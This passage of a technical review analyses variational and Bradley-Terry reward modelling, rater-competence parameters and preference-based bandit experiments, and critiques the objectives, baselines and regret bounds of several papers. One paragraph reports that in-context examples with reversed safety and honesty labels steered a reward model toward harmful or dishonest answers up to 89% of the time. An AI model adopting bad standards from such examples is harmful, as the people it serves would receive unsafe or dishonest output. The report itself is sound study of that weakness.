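| Two attributes (Llama 2, 7B) | 47.2 | 49.5 | 76.4 |

Poddar and colleagues removed the UltraFeedback pairs on which all users agreed, so with two users, a model that doesn't know which user it is predicting has little chance of beating 50%. The results show that a few labels can identify a user type, but not how much this would improve a reward model on ordinary data, where people agree on many pairs.

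Their objective averages the expected log-likelihood over comparisons, then subtracts the whole divergence. By the derivation above, a user with $n$ comparisons should contribute a sum of $n$ log-likelihoods and one divergence, so averaging gives the divergence $n$ times too much weight. If two equally common user types disagree on every pair, knowing the type can improve the log-likelihood by at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ per comparison. But a $q$ that fully separates the types has an average divergence of at least $\ln 2$, so separating them cannot raise the averaged objective. With a sum over eight comparisons, the log-likelihood could improve by up to 5.5 for the same divergence.

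When the divergence is weighted too heavily, $q$ shrinks back to the prior and $z$ stops carrying information, a failure called posterior collapse. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows cases in which the latent vectors of different user types became indistinguishable. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) includes a coefficient for tuning the weight on the divergence. With a coefficient below 1, however, the objective may no longer be a lower bound on the log-probability of the data.

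Some implementations average only during training. The version in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) sets the spread of $q$ to zero at evaluation, so predictions use a single value of $z$ and do not account for any remaining uncertainty about the user.

Discrete latent variables are easier, because a sum replaces the integral. Dubey, De Peuter and colleagues (2026), in *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, assume that each choice follows one of $K$ sets of priorities, such as low cost or safety. With $\eta_k$ for the share of choices that follow set $k$, the likelihood of a comparison is

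$$\sum_{k=1}^K\eta_k\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{U_k(\text{chosen})-U_k(\text{rejected})}{\sqrt2\,s_u}\right),$$

where $U_k$ is the utility under set $k$ and $s_u$ is the noise in the person's judgement. Every comparison has its own hidden assignment, so the number of latent variables grows with the data, as in Neyman and Scott's example. Summing over the assignments avoids the bias. Only the priorities and shares remain unknown, and Dubey and colleagues fit a distribution to them with an ELBO. Because the assignment is new for each comparison, the model suits one person whose priorities change from task to task better than a population with stable tastes.

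### Variational Reward Modeling

The latent variables can also describe how a judgement comes about. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VRM*, assume that a rater first decides which objectives matter for a prompt and then judges qualities of the response such as coherence. Their method, Variational Reward Modeling, has two kinds of latent variable:

- The objective weights $w$ depend on the prompt. They are positive and add up to one, and both their prior and their fitted distribution are Dirichlet.
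- The semantic features $z$ depend on the prompt and the response. Their prior is a standard normal distribution, and their fitted distribution is normal with a mean and variance that a network computes.

The choice probability is $\sigma\big(r(w,z^+)-r(w,z^-)\big)$, where $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the features of the chosen and rejected responses. For each comparison, training maximises

$$\mathbb E_q\ln\sigma\big(r(w,z^+)-r(w,z^-)\big)-\mathrm{KL}_w-\mathrm{KL}_{z^+}-\mathrm{KL}_{z^-},$$

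with one divergence from the prior for each latent variable. One random draw of $w$ and the features estimates the expectation. A further term pulls the weights towards a target that Liu and colleagues compute from the chosen response's ratings for attributes such as honesty and helpfulness.

They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from GPT-4, and compared it with an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model. Accuracy, in percent, was:

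| Test | Bradley-Terry | Variational Reward Modeling |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, chat | 94.04 | 97.11 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 93.02 | 94.23 |
| RewardBench, safety | 76.66 | 85.41 |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 86.62 | 89.72 |
| UltraFeedback, cleaned subset | 88.98 | 92.36 |

The paper's table labels the last row as a RewardBench total, but the text describes it as UltraFeedback accuracy. The text is probably right, since the averages of the four RewardBench categories are 87.6 and 91.6.

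Liu and colleagues also trained chatbots with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the new reward model raised the win rate on Arena-Hard from 60.4% to 84.0%. On AlpacaEval 2, another test in which a language model judges the answers, the raw win rate rose from 44.75% to 48.14%, but the length-corrected win rate fell from 55.33% to 52.03%. A 7-billion-parameter model improved on both AlpacaEval measures, so the results don't consistently suggest that the method rewards length.

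The printed objective is seriously flawed because it never scores an informative reward model higher than a useless one. The reward depends on the two responses only through $z^+$ and $z^-$, which have the same prior. Under the prior, each response is equally likely to win, so the average probability of the observed choice is 1/2, whatever the reward function. The ELBO can't exceed the logarithm of this average, which is about −0.69. A model that gives every response the same reward and keeps $q$ equal to the prior already reaches that value.

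Training evidently did produce an informative model, probably because the implementation gives the divergences less weight than the formula does, or because training stops well before the minimum. The divergences then penalise the amount of information about the prompt and response that reaches the reward. This may be a good way to prevent overfitting, but it has little to do with averaging over a rater's possible errors.

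The paper's theory doesn't settle the matter either. Its bound on the error rate has a square-root term containing the sum of the divergences over all $N$ training pairs, divided by $2N-1$. If the divergence averages 1 per pair, this term adds about 0.71 to the training error for any large $N$, so the bound doesn't rule out a model that does worse than a coin flip.

An ablation without the attribute ratings showed no noticeable loss of accuracy, so the ratings don't explain the gains. The experiments don't separate the effect of the divergences from that of the new architecture. Training the same network without the divergences would separate them.

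### Variational in-context reward modelling

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) ran a test of this kind on their own method in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*. Their reward model reads several example comparisons before it rates a response, so a developer can change the standard it applies without retraining it. The latent variable is the probability $\pi$ that a rater applying the standard shown in the examples prefers the chosen response.

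The network returns two numbers for each response, a utility $u$ and a confidence $c$. They determine a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1, with mean $\mu$ and concentration $\tau$:

$$\mu=\sigma(u_{\text{chosen}}-u_{\text{rejected}}),\qquad \tau=\ln(1+e^{c_{\text{chosen}}})+\ln(1+e^{c_{\text{rejected}}})+1 .$$

The mean is the Bradley-Terry probability, and a higher $\tau$ makes the distribution narrower. The prior is uniform. With $N$ examples in the prompt and a constant $\kappa$, the loss is

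$$-\mathbb E_q[\ln\pi]+\frac{\kappa}{N}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\text{uniform}\big).$$

Both parts have exact formulas, so training needs no random draws. At $\kappa/N=1$ this is the ordinary negative ELBO. Hong and colleagues prove that for a single pair the loss has exactly one minimum, at

$$\mu=\frac{1+N/\kappa}{2+N/\kappa},\qquad \tau=2+\frac N\kappa .$$

This is the posterior after $N/\kappa$ identical choices. For $\kappa=N=1$ it gives $\mu=2/3$, the correct Bayesian answer after one choice. With their preferred $\kappa=0.1$, the loss counts a single choice as ten when there is one example in the prompt, and as 160 when there are sixteen.

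The corresponding utility gap is $\ln(1+N/\kappa)$, or 2.4 and 5.1 in these two cases. The gap therefore no longer goes to infinity when the data are one-sided. But the target is the same for every pair, whether the choice was easy or close. The network still needs conflicting choices for similar pairs to learn which pairs are close.

The main models were language models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, trained with 1 to 16 examples per prompt. On RM-Bench, a benchmark of response pairs, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 60.5% accuracy with one example, 67.6% with eight and 70.8% with 64. A Bradley-Terry model with twice as many parameters, trained on the same preference data, reached 70.2% without examples. The difference of 0.6 points is smaller than the new method's standard deviation across runs, which was 1.0. Giving the Bradley-Terry model 64 examples lowered its accuracy to 67.8%,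 since it had not been trained to use them.

The clearest comparison kept the base model, data and prompt format the same and changed only the loss. Hong and colleagues reversed a fraction of the example labels and checked whether the model followed the reversed standard on the same fraction of new pairs. The average deviation was:

| Loss | 4 examples | 16 examples | 32 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
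| Bradley-Terry | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Variational, no divergence | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Variational, fixed divergence weight | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Variational, weight $\kappa/N$ | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

The Beta distribution without the divergence does no better than Bradley-Terry, so the improvement comes from the divergence. However, the test is an odd measure of calibration. If 30% of the examples are reversed, a well-calibrated model should give the original standard a probability of about 70% on each new pair. It would then rank every pair by the original standard, and its error on the test would be 0.3. Comparing the predicted probabilities $\mu$ with the reversed fraction would be more informative.

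The examples can also steer the model towards bad standards. When the labels on safety and honesty data were reversed, so that the examples favoured harmful or dishonest answers, the model followed them up to 89% of the time. In terms of the combined loss, the method learns to reproduce the $\vartheta$ behind the examples and has no separate $\theta$ to correct it.

Hong and colleagues also used the model to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, giving each response the reward $\ln(1+e^c)\,u$. The trained model solved 53.8% of 500 test problems, compared with 51.4% when trained with the Bradley-Terry reward and 50.4% when the reward came from a program that checks the final answer. The lead over Bradley-Terry is 12 problems, and with $\kappa=0.5$ the trained model solved only 50.2%. Because the formula multiplies $u$ by a confidence term, moving the arbitrary zero point of $u$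 can also change which response gets the higher reward.

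## How the combined loss compares with Bradley-Terry training

### One rater and no scores

The trajectory loss turned into a Bradley-Terry fit with a Gaussian penalty once we eliminated $\theta$, and the same holds for any combined loss with one rater and no scores. The algebra is short. For one coordinate with prior mean $\mu_0$ and prior variance $s^2$, the terms that contain $\theta$ are

$$\tfrac{\lambda^2}{2}(\theta-\vartheta)^2+\frac{(\theta-\mu_0)^2}{2s^2}.$$

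Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\theta-\mu_0=\frac{s^2}{s^2+1/\lambda^2}\,(\vartheta-\mu_0),$$

and substituting this back leaves

$$\tfrac12(\vartheta-\mu_0)^2\,\frac{1/\lambda^2+s^2}{(s^2+1/\lambda^2)^2}=\frac{(\vartheta-\mu_0)^2}{2\,(s^2+1/\lambda^2)}.$$

With several coordinates, we can rotate the axes until $\Sigma_0$ is diagonal and treat each coordinate separately. The rotation doesn't affect the coupling term, which depends only on a distance. The combined loss becomes

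$$\sum_n\ln\!\big(1+e^{-\beta x_n^\top\vartheta}\big)+\tfrac12(\vartheta-\mu_0)^\top\big(\Sigma_0+I/\lambda^2\big)^{-1}(\vartheta-\mu_0).$$

The covariance is a sum because the rater's parameters are the true ones plus an independent error, and the variances of independent quantities add.

If $\mu_0=0$ and $\Sigma_0=s^2I$, $\theta$ is a shrunken copy of $\vartheta$ and ranks outputs exactly as an L2-penalised Bradley-Terry model does. A prior variance of 1 with $\lambda=1$ gives the same $\vartheta$ as a prior variance of 2 with a perfect rater. A developer who tunes the penalty on held-out comparisons covers both cases without having to specify $\lambda$.

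An unequal prior can change how features rank in importance. Suppose $\lambda=2$, the prior mean is zero, and the prior standard deviations are 0.25 for length and 1 for correctness. If the fitted rater parameters are 1 for length and 0.5 for correctness, the shrinkage factors are 0.2 and 0.8, so the reward parameters are 0.2 and 0.4. The rater cares more about length, but the estimated reward depends more on correctness, only because the developer assumed in advance that length matters little.

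The combined loss differs in substance from Bradley-Terry training when the data include scores, which can contradict the rater, or come from several raters. The two also differ when a learner needs to know how uncertain its estimate of $\theta$ is, because one rater's error leaves uncertainty that more comparisons cannot remove.

### Several raters

With several raters, each rater $i$ has parameters $\vartheta_i$, a deliberateness $\beta_i$ and a knowledgeability $\lambda_i$. Without scores, the loss is

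$$\sum_i\Big[\sum_{n}\ln\!\big(1+e^{-\beta_i x_{i,n}^\top\vartheta_i}\big)+\tfrac{\lambda_i^2}{2}\lVert\theta-\vartheta_i\rVert^2\Big]+\tfrac12(\theta-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(\theta-\mu_0).$$

Agnihotri and colleagues describe this extension as giving each rater one copy of the preference term and one copy of the whole prior part. Taken literally, this would also repeat the prior on $\theta$, and with ten raters that prior's standard deviation would shrink by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$. Only the coupling term in the prior part should be repeated.

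If each rater has labelled enough pairs to determine $\vartheta_i$, the best $\theta$ is

$$\theta=\Big(\Sigma_0^{-1}+\sum_i\lambda_i^2I\Big)^{-1}\Big(\Sigma_0^{-1}\mu_0+\sum_i\lambda_i^2\vartheta_i\Big).$$

The number of labels doesn't appear in this formula. In pooled Bradley-Terry training, by contrast, a rater's influence grows with every label.

For example, suppose two raters compare outputs that differ by one unit of a single feature. Both raters have $\beta=1$, and the prior on $\theta$ is standard normal. Rater A has $\lambda=1$ and gives 900 labels, of which 793 favour the output with more of the feature, so $\vartheta_A\approx2$. Rater B has $\lambda=3$ and gives 100 labels that split evenly, so $\vartheta_B=0$.

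Pooling all the labels gives 843 choices out of 1,000 for the first output, and the Bradley-Terry estimate is $\ln(843/157)\approx1.68$. The combined model gives

$$\theta=\frac{1\cdot2+9\cdot0}{1+1+9}\approx0.18.$$

Minimising the complete loss with $\vartheta_A$ and $\vartheta_B$ unknown gives 0.23. The estimate is slightly higher because 100 labels leave some doubt about what B thinks.

The pooled estimate is better for predicting labels from the same mix of raters, since it correctly predicts that 84% of them will favour the first output. It would also suit a product whose users resemble A and B in a ratio of nine to one. The combined estimate is better if there is one correct answer and the developer has good reason to trust B more, for instance because B did better on a calibration task. Without such a reason, the estimate mostly reflects the developer's guesses about $\lambda$:

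| $\lambda_A$ | $\lambda_B$ | Combined estimate of $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.64 |

The result also depends on whether A is one person. If the 900 labels came from 900 people with independent errors and $\lambda=1$ each, their errors would average out, and averaging over each person's parameters would give $\theta\approx2.1$, even with B's labels included. A developer who merges many annotators into one "rater" with a low $\lambda$ would lose most of the information in their labels. Treating one prolific annotator as many people would give that person's labels too much weight.

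### The bandit experiments

Agnihotri and colleagues test their bandit algorithm on synthetic data. By default there are ten outputs with four features each, 20 offline comparisons and 100 rounds in which the learner picks an output and sees a score. They measure cumulative regret, the total reward the learner misses by not picking the best output every time, and average the results over five runs. If the best output has a reward of 0.9 and the learner picks one with 0.6, that round adds 0.3 to the regret.

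Regret fell as the rater's $\lambda$ or $\beta$ rose and as the number of comparisons grew. Even five comparisons from what the paper calls a mediocre expert reduced it by 25 to 50%. This is plausible for such a small problem, because identifying the best of ten equally likely outputs takes about 3.3 bits and each comparison can supply up to one. But the expert was mediocre only because $\beta$ was 5. With $\lambda$ at its default of 100, the rater's opinions were almost perfect, and the mistakes came from careless choices.

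Two baselines ignore the comparisons. One is ordinary posterior sampling, and the other is LinTS, an established version of Thompson sampling for linear rewards. Cumulative regret in four further settings was:

| Features | Correlation between outputs | Posterior sampling | LinTS | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 58.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 61.4 | 56.3 | 34.0 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 60.4 | 55.7 | 34.1 |
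| 5 | 0.8 | 64.2 | 59.6 | 34.8 |

The combined loss reduced regret by 39 to 46% in these settings. From the easiest setting to the hardest, its regret rose by 2.1, compared with 6.0 for posterior sampling. Its regret varies by about 2 to 3 between runs, so its results in the four settings are hard to tell apart. All these gains show that comparisons help a learner that would otherwise start without any, but not that this loss uses them better than another would.

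In an extension, the learner can request a new comparison when the estimated rewards of its top two outputs are similar. It then refits the model before picking an output, and a penalty for the request is subtracted from its reward for that round. Agnihotri and colleagues ran this version for 300 rounds with a less knowledgeable rater ($\lambda=10$) and averaged the results over 100 runs. They leave open how similar the two rewards must be before the learner should request a comparison, and call the results preliminary.

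### The DPO baseline

The third baseline does use the comparisons. Agnihotri and colleagues call it Hybrid-DPO, and it applies direct preference optimisation to the offline data before learning from scores. Its policy has one adjustable number $\psi_i$ for each output and picks output $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\psi_i}$. For a chosen output $c$ and a rejected output $r$, the DPO loss is

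$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\tau\ln\frac{\pi(c)}{\pi(r)}-\tau\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r)}\right).$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is uniform, so the second logarithm is zero. The first logarithm is $\psi_c-\psi_r$, which leaves $-\ln\sigma(\tau\psi_c-\tau\psi_r)$. This is the Bradley-Terry loss with a separate reward $\tau\psi_i$ for every output.

The experiments include a Bradley-Terry fit to the same labels, but this fit is at a disadvantage. It has no features, so a comparison between two outputs gives no information about the other eight. With 20 random pairs, about one output in five appears in at most two of them. The fit also has no prior to limit the reward of an output that wins all its comparisons.

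Its exploration is also weaker, because the learner picks a random output in 16% of rounds even late in the experiment, while posterior sampling explores less as evidence accumulates. The baseline does have one unfair advantage, because Agnihotri and colleagues shift its rewards so that the lowest one equals the true lowest reward. This shift supplies the missing level but not the unit. Because the methods differ in so many ways, a lower regret than Hybrid-DPO's can't be credited to the rater parameters.

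### The missing baseline

A fairer baseline would fit a Bradley-Terry model to the same features, with the same prior. Agnihotri and colleagues consider a similar baseline, which fits a reward model to the comparisons, converts them to pseudo-rewards and gives these to an ordinary bandit algorithm. They reject it because converting one kind of feedback into another "compromises the validity of any fair comparison".

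The concern is reasonable for pseudo-rewards, since Bradley-Terry rewards have no natural level or unit. *Latent Preference Bandits* (2025) describes fitting a Bradley-Terry model to each cluster in the data and then scaling the results to a suitable range, such as 1 to 5 for film ratings. The choice of range can be arbitrary, but it determines how large a difference in reward the bandit algorithm assumes.

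But a fair baseline doesn't need pseudo-rewards:

1. Fit $\theta$ to the comparisons by Bradley-Terry, with the same prior and the same known $\beta$ as the combined loss.
2. Turn the posterior into a normal distribution with the Laplace approximation.
3. Use this distribution as the prior for the scores. Both are normal, so each update has an exact formula.
4. In each round, draw one $\theta$ from the current distribution and pick the best output.

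The known $\beta$ fixes the reward's scale, and a linear reward without a constant feature fixes its offset. With four features, the calculation would take almost no time. Hybrid-DPO already learns rewards from comparisons and then updates them with scores, so the objection to changing the type of feedback would apply to it too.

An even simpler test is to set $\lambda$ to infinity in the combined loss, which then fits $\theta$ directly to both the scores and the comparisons. Under the default settings, this would hardly change the result. At $\lambda=100$ and $\beta=10$, the rater's error in one weight changes a choice probability by at most about 2.5 percentage points for outputs one unit apart in that feature. For a single feature, an estimate of the weight from 20 comparisons has a variance of at least 0.002, and the rater's error adds 0.0001, an increase of at most 5%.

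A small calculation shows where the rater parameters would start to matter. Take one feature, a standard normal prior and ten scores with unit noise, each for an output with feature value 1. Suppose the comparisons measure $\vartheta$ with a standard deviation of 0.1, and treat that measurement as normal. The typical error in the estimate of $\theta$ (the root mean square) is then:

| True $\lambda$ | Bradley-Terry plus scores ($\vartheta=\theta$) | Combined loss, correct $\lambda$ | Scores alone |
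|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

At the default $\lambda$, the two losses perform equally well, and both are far better than ignoring the comparisons. At $\lambda=1$, assuming a perfect rater triples the error compared with using no comparisons. The combined loss avoids this damage but gains little from such a poor rater. Its main advantage over both alternatives is around $\lambda=3$, where the rater is informative but noticeably wrong.

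Agnihotri and colleagues varied $\lambda$ and found that their algorithm benefits more from the offline data when the rater is more knowledgeable. This doesn't replace the missing test, which requires a second learner trained on the same labels under the assumption that $\vartheta=\theta$.

### Tests with wrong assumptions

Both papers test what happens when the learner has the wrong idea of the rater:

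| Test | True rater | What the learner assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy rater | Always picks the output they rate higher | Logistic choices with a finite $\beta$ |
| Wrong $\lambda$ | $\lambda=1000$ | Other values of $\lambda$ |
| Wrong $\beta$ | $\beta=10$ | Other values of $\beta$ |
| Unknown $\beta$ (bandit only) | $\lambda=10{,}000$ | An estimate of $\beta$ from the comparisons |

The bandit algorithm of Agnihotri and colleagues still beat its baselines when $\lambda$ was wrong, when $\beta$ was estimated or wrong, and when the rater was greedy, though larger errors in $\beta$ made it perform worse. They report the same pattern for trajectories.

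These tests are mild because all the raters are good. A greedy rater makes no careless mistakes, so the labels are cleaner than the learner's model implies. In the trajectory version, the greedy rater had a $\lambda$ of 10 or 1,000, and even at $\lambda=10$ it was off by only about 0.1 per weight. A rater with $\beta=10$ rarely picks a clearly worse output, so a learner that overestimates $\beta$ has few bad choices to overweight.

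A harder test would pair a poor rater with a learner that overestimates the rater. Suppose the true $\lambda$ is 1, the learner assumes 100, and the rater has labelled enough pairs to determine $\vartheta$ exactly. In the fitted model, the rater's opinion counts as much as 10,000 unit-noise scores. After 100 rounds of scores for an output with feature value 1, the estimate would have moved only about 1% of the way from the rater's value to the user's. With the correct $\lambda$ and a standard normal prior, the scores would carry 98% of the weight. The harm would be smaller with only 20 comparisons, because $\vartheta$ would be less certain and could move together with $\theta$, but RLHF datasets usually have many thousands of comparisons.

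### What the regret bounds cover

Both papers prove regret bounds only for their idealised algorithms. For bandits, Agnihotri and colleagues first use the comparisons to build a set of promising outputs, those that won at least once or never appeared. If the set is small and very probably contains the best output, posterior sampling has little left to learn. The bound therefore depends on the set's expected size and the probability that it excludes the best output. They conclude that with many comparisons from a nearly perfect rater, the set shrinks to one output and regret stays constant however long the learner runs.

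After enough comparisons by a perfect rater, this set contains nine of the ten outputs rather than shrinking to one, because every output except the worst has won at least once. In the same limit, with 100 rounds, the appendix's formula for the set's expected size gives 0.01 outputs. The conclusion about constant regret may still be true, since enough comparisons from a perfect rater do reveal the best output, but proving it requires a different set.

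For trajectories, Agnihotri and colleagues bound *simple regret*, the difference in reward between the best policy and the final one. With $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps and $K$ online episodes, the bound is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{S^2AH^3/K}$. It also goes to zero exponentially fast as the number $N$ of offline comparisons grows.

The dependence on $N$ can't be right for an imperfect rater, because the rater's error remains however many comparisons they give. In the earlier example with $\lambda=2$, the rater's weight on length was exactly 0.5, and the true weight had a 19% chance of being negative. If a learner therefore always chooses the longer of two trajectories that differ in length by one unit, its expected regret is about 0.05. More comparisons from this rater, whether offline or online, wouldn't reduce this regret.

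The bound misses this error because of how the proof counts mistakes. It counts a choice as wrong if the rater picks the trajectory that they themselves rate lower, so a rater who consistently follows a mistaken opinion makes no mistakes. The bound on the mistake probability contains the term

$$\exp\!\big(-\beta B\sqrt{2\ln(2\sqrt d\,N)}/\lambda-\beta\Delta_{\min}\big),$$

where $B$ limits the size of the features and $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest reward gap among the offline pairs. This term gets smaller as $\lambda$ falls, so the formula makes a less knowledgeable rater look more reliable.

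### RiverSwim and MountainCar

Agnihotri and colleagues test the trajectory version on two standard problems. In RiverSwim, a small reward is available downstream, but an agent must keep swimming against the current to reach a large one. In MountainCar, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. In both, the learner must find a sequence of actions whose benefit comes late.

The main comparison used a rater with $\lambda=50$ and $\beta=10$, and 1,000 offline comparisons. The method had lower regret than two earlier algorithms, LPbRL and Dueling Posterior Sampling. LPbRL learns only from online comparisons because its design doesn't specify how to use offline ones, so the method started with 1,000 labels that LPbRL didn't have. Dueling Posterior Sampling is a better test because it also samples from a posterior, and Agnihotri and colleagues initialised its reward and transition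 models with the offline data. But it uses a different model of preferences, so its higher regret could come from that model, from how it samples, or from having no parameters for the rater's competence.

The paper also compares its method with DPO and IPO, two related methods that train a policy on preferences without a reward model. Both trained small neural networks on the offline data alone. The paper's method did better, which the paper presents as evidence that online comparisons are necessary for finding the best policy. However, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the extra online data from that of the loss.

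None of these experiments can show that the rater parameters improve the estimate itself. Trajectory comparisons have no scores, so the reduction at the start of this section applies. With a standard normal prior, $\lambda=50$ changes the prior variance for $\vartheta$ from 1 to 1.0004. The reward part of the loss is therefore almost exactly L2-penalised Bradley-Terry, and the results are better read as evidence for combining Bradley-Terry with posterior sampling and offline data.

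### Image generation

The Pick-a-Pic experiment uses choices by real people. The dataset has more than 500,000 examples, each with a prompt, two generated images and a record of which one the person preferred. Agnihotri and colleagues use 50,000 examples as offline data and set aside 15,000 for evaluation and 10,000 for exploration. They group similar prompts, shrink the images to 128 by 128 pixels and train a small network for 100,000 episodes per group. LPbRL would need too much computation here, so the only baseline is Dueling Posterior Sampling.

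People supplied only the offline choices. During online training, a program compared images using a weighted sum of two automatic scores, 0.7 for ImageReward, a model of human preferences, and 0.3 for an aesthetic score. Agnihotri and colleagues treated this program as a perfect rater, with infinite $\lambda$ and $\beta$. They evaluated the final images with the same weighted sum, averaged over ten generations.

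The method reached a higher final reward than Dueling Posterior Sampling in the paper's examples, and took 3.73 hours to train instead of 3.52. This shows that it can optimize the automatic score in a much larger problem than RiverSwim. It is weak evidence that people would prefer the images, because the same score guided the training and judged the result. The online rater was also perfect, so the experiment did not test how well the rater parameters handle imperfect raters. A stronger test would have new people judge the final images and include a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same 50,000 choices.

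### Later work

A comparison of the bandit method with a Bradley-Terry reward model on the same features doesn't appear to have been published as of October 2026. Agnihotri's dissertation adds a figure that compares the bandit method with DPO and IPO, but lists none for the Bradley-Terry comparison.

Theory for the plain model has since advanced. In bandits where the learner picks pairs and sees only choices, many regret bounds contain a factor that becomes very large when some choices are highly predictable. This factor is usually $1/(p(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability of the more likely choice in the most predictable pair. It is about 144 when $p=0.993$. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, prove a bound that does not depend unfavourably on this factor, for general classes of reward functions as well as linear ones. They conclude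 that learning from choices can be as statistically efficient as learning from rewards directly.

This weakens one argument for collecting scores, which is that comparisons are less informative. It doesn't help when the rater is mistaken, because Ben Yahmed and colleagues assume that choices follow the true reward. If choices follow the rater's opinion $\vartheta$ instead, an efficient learner only learns that opinion sooner.
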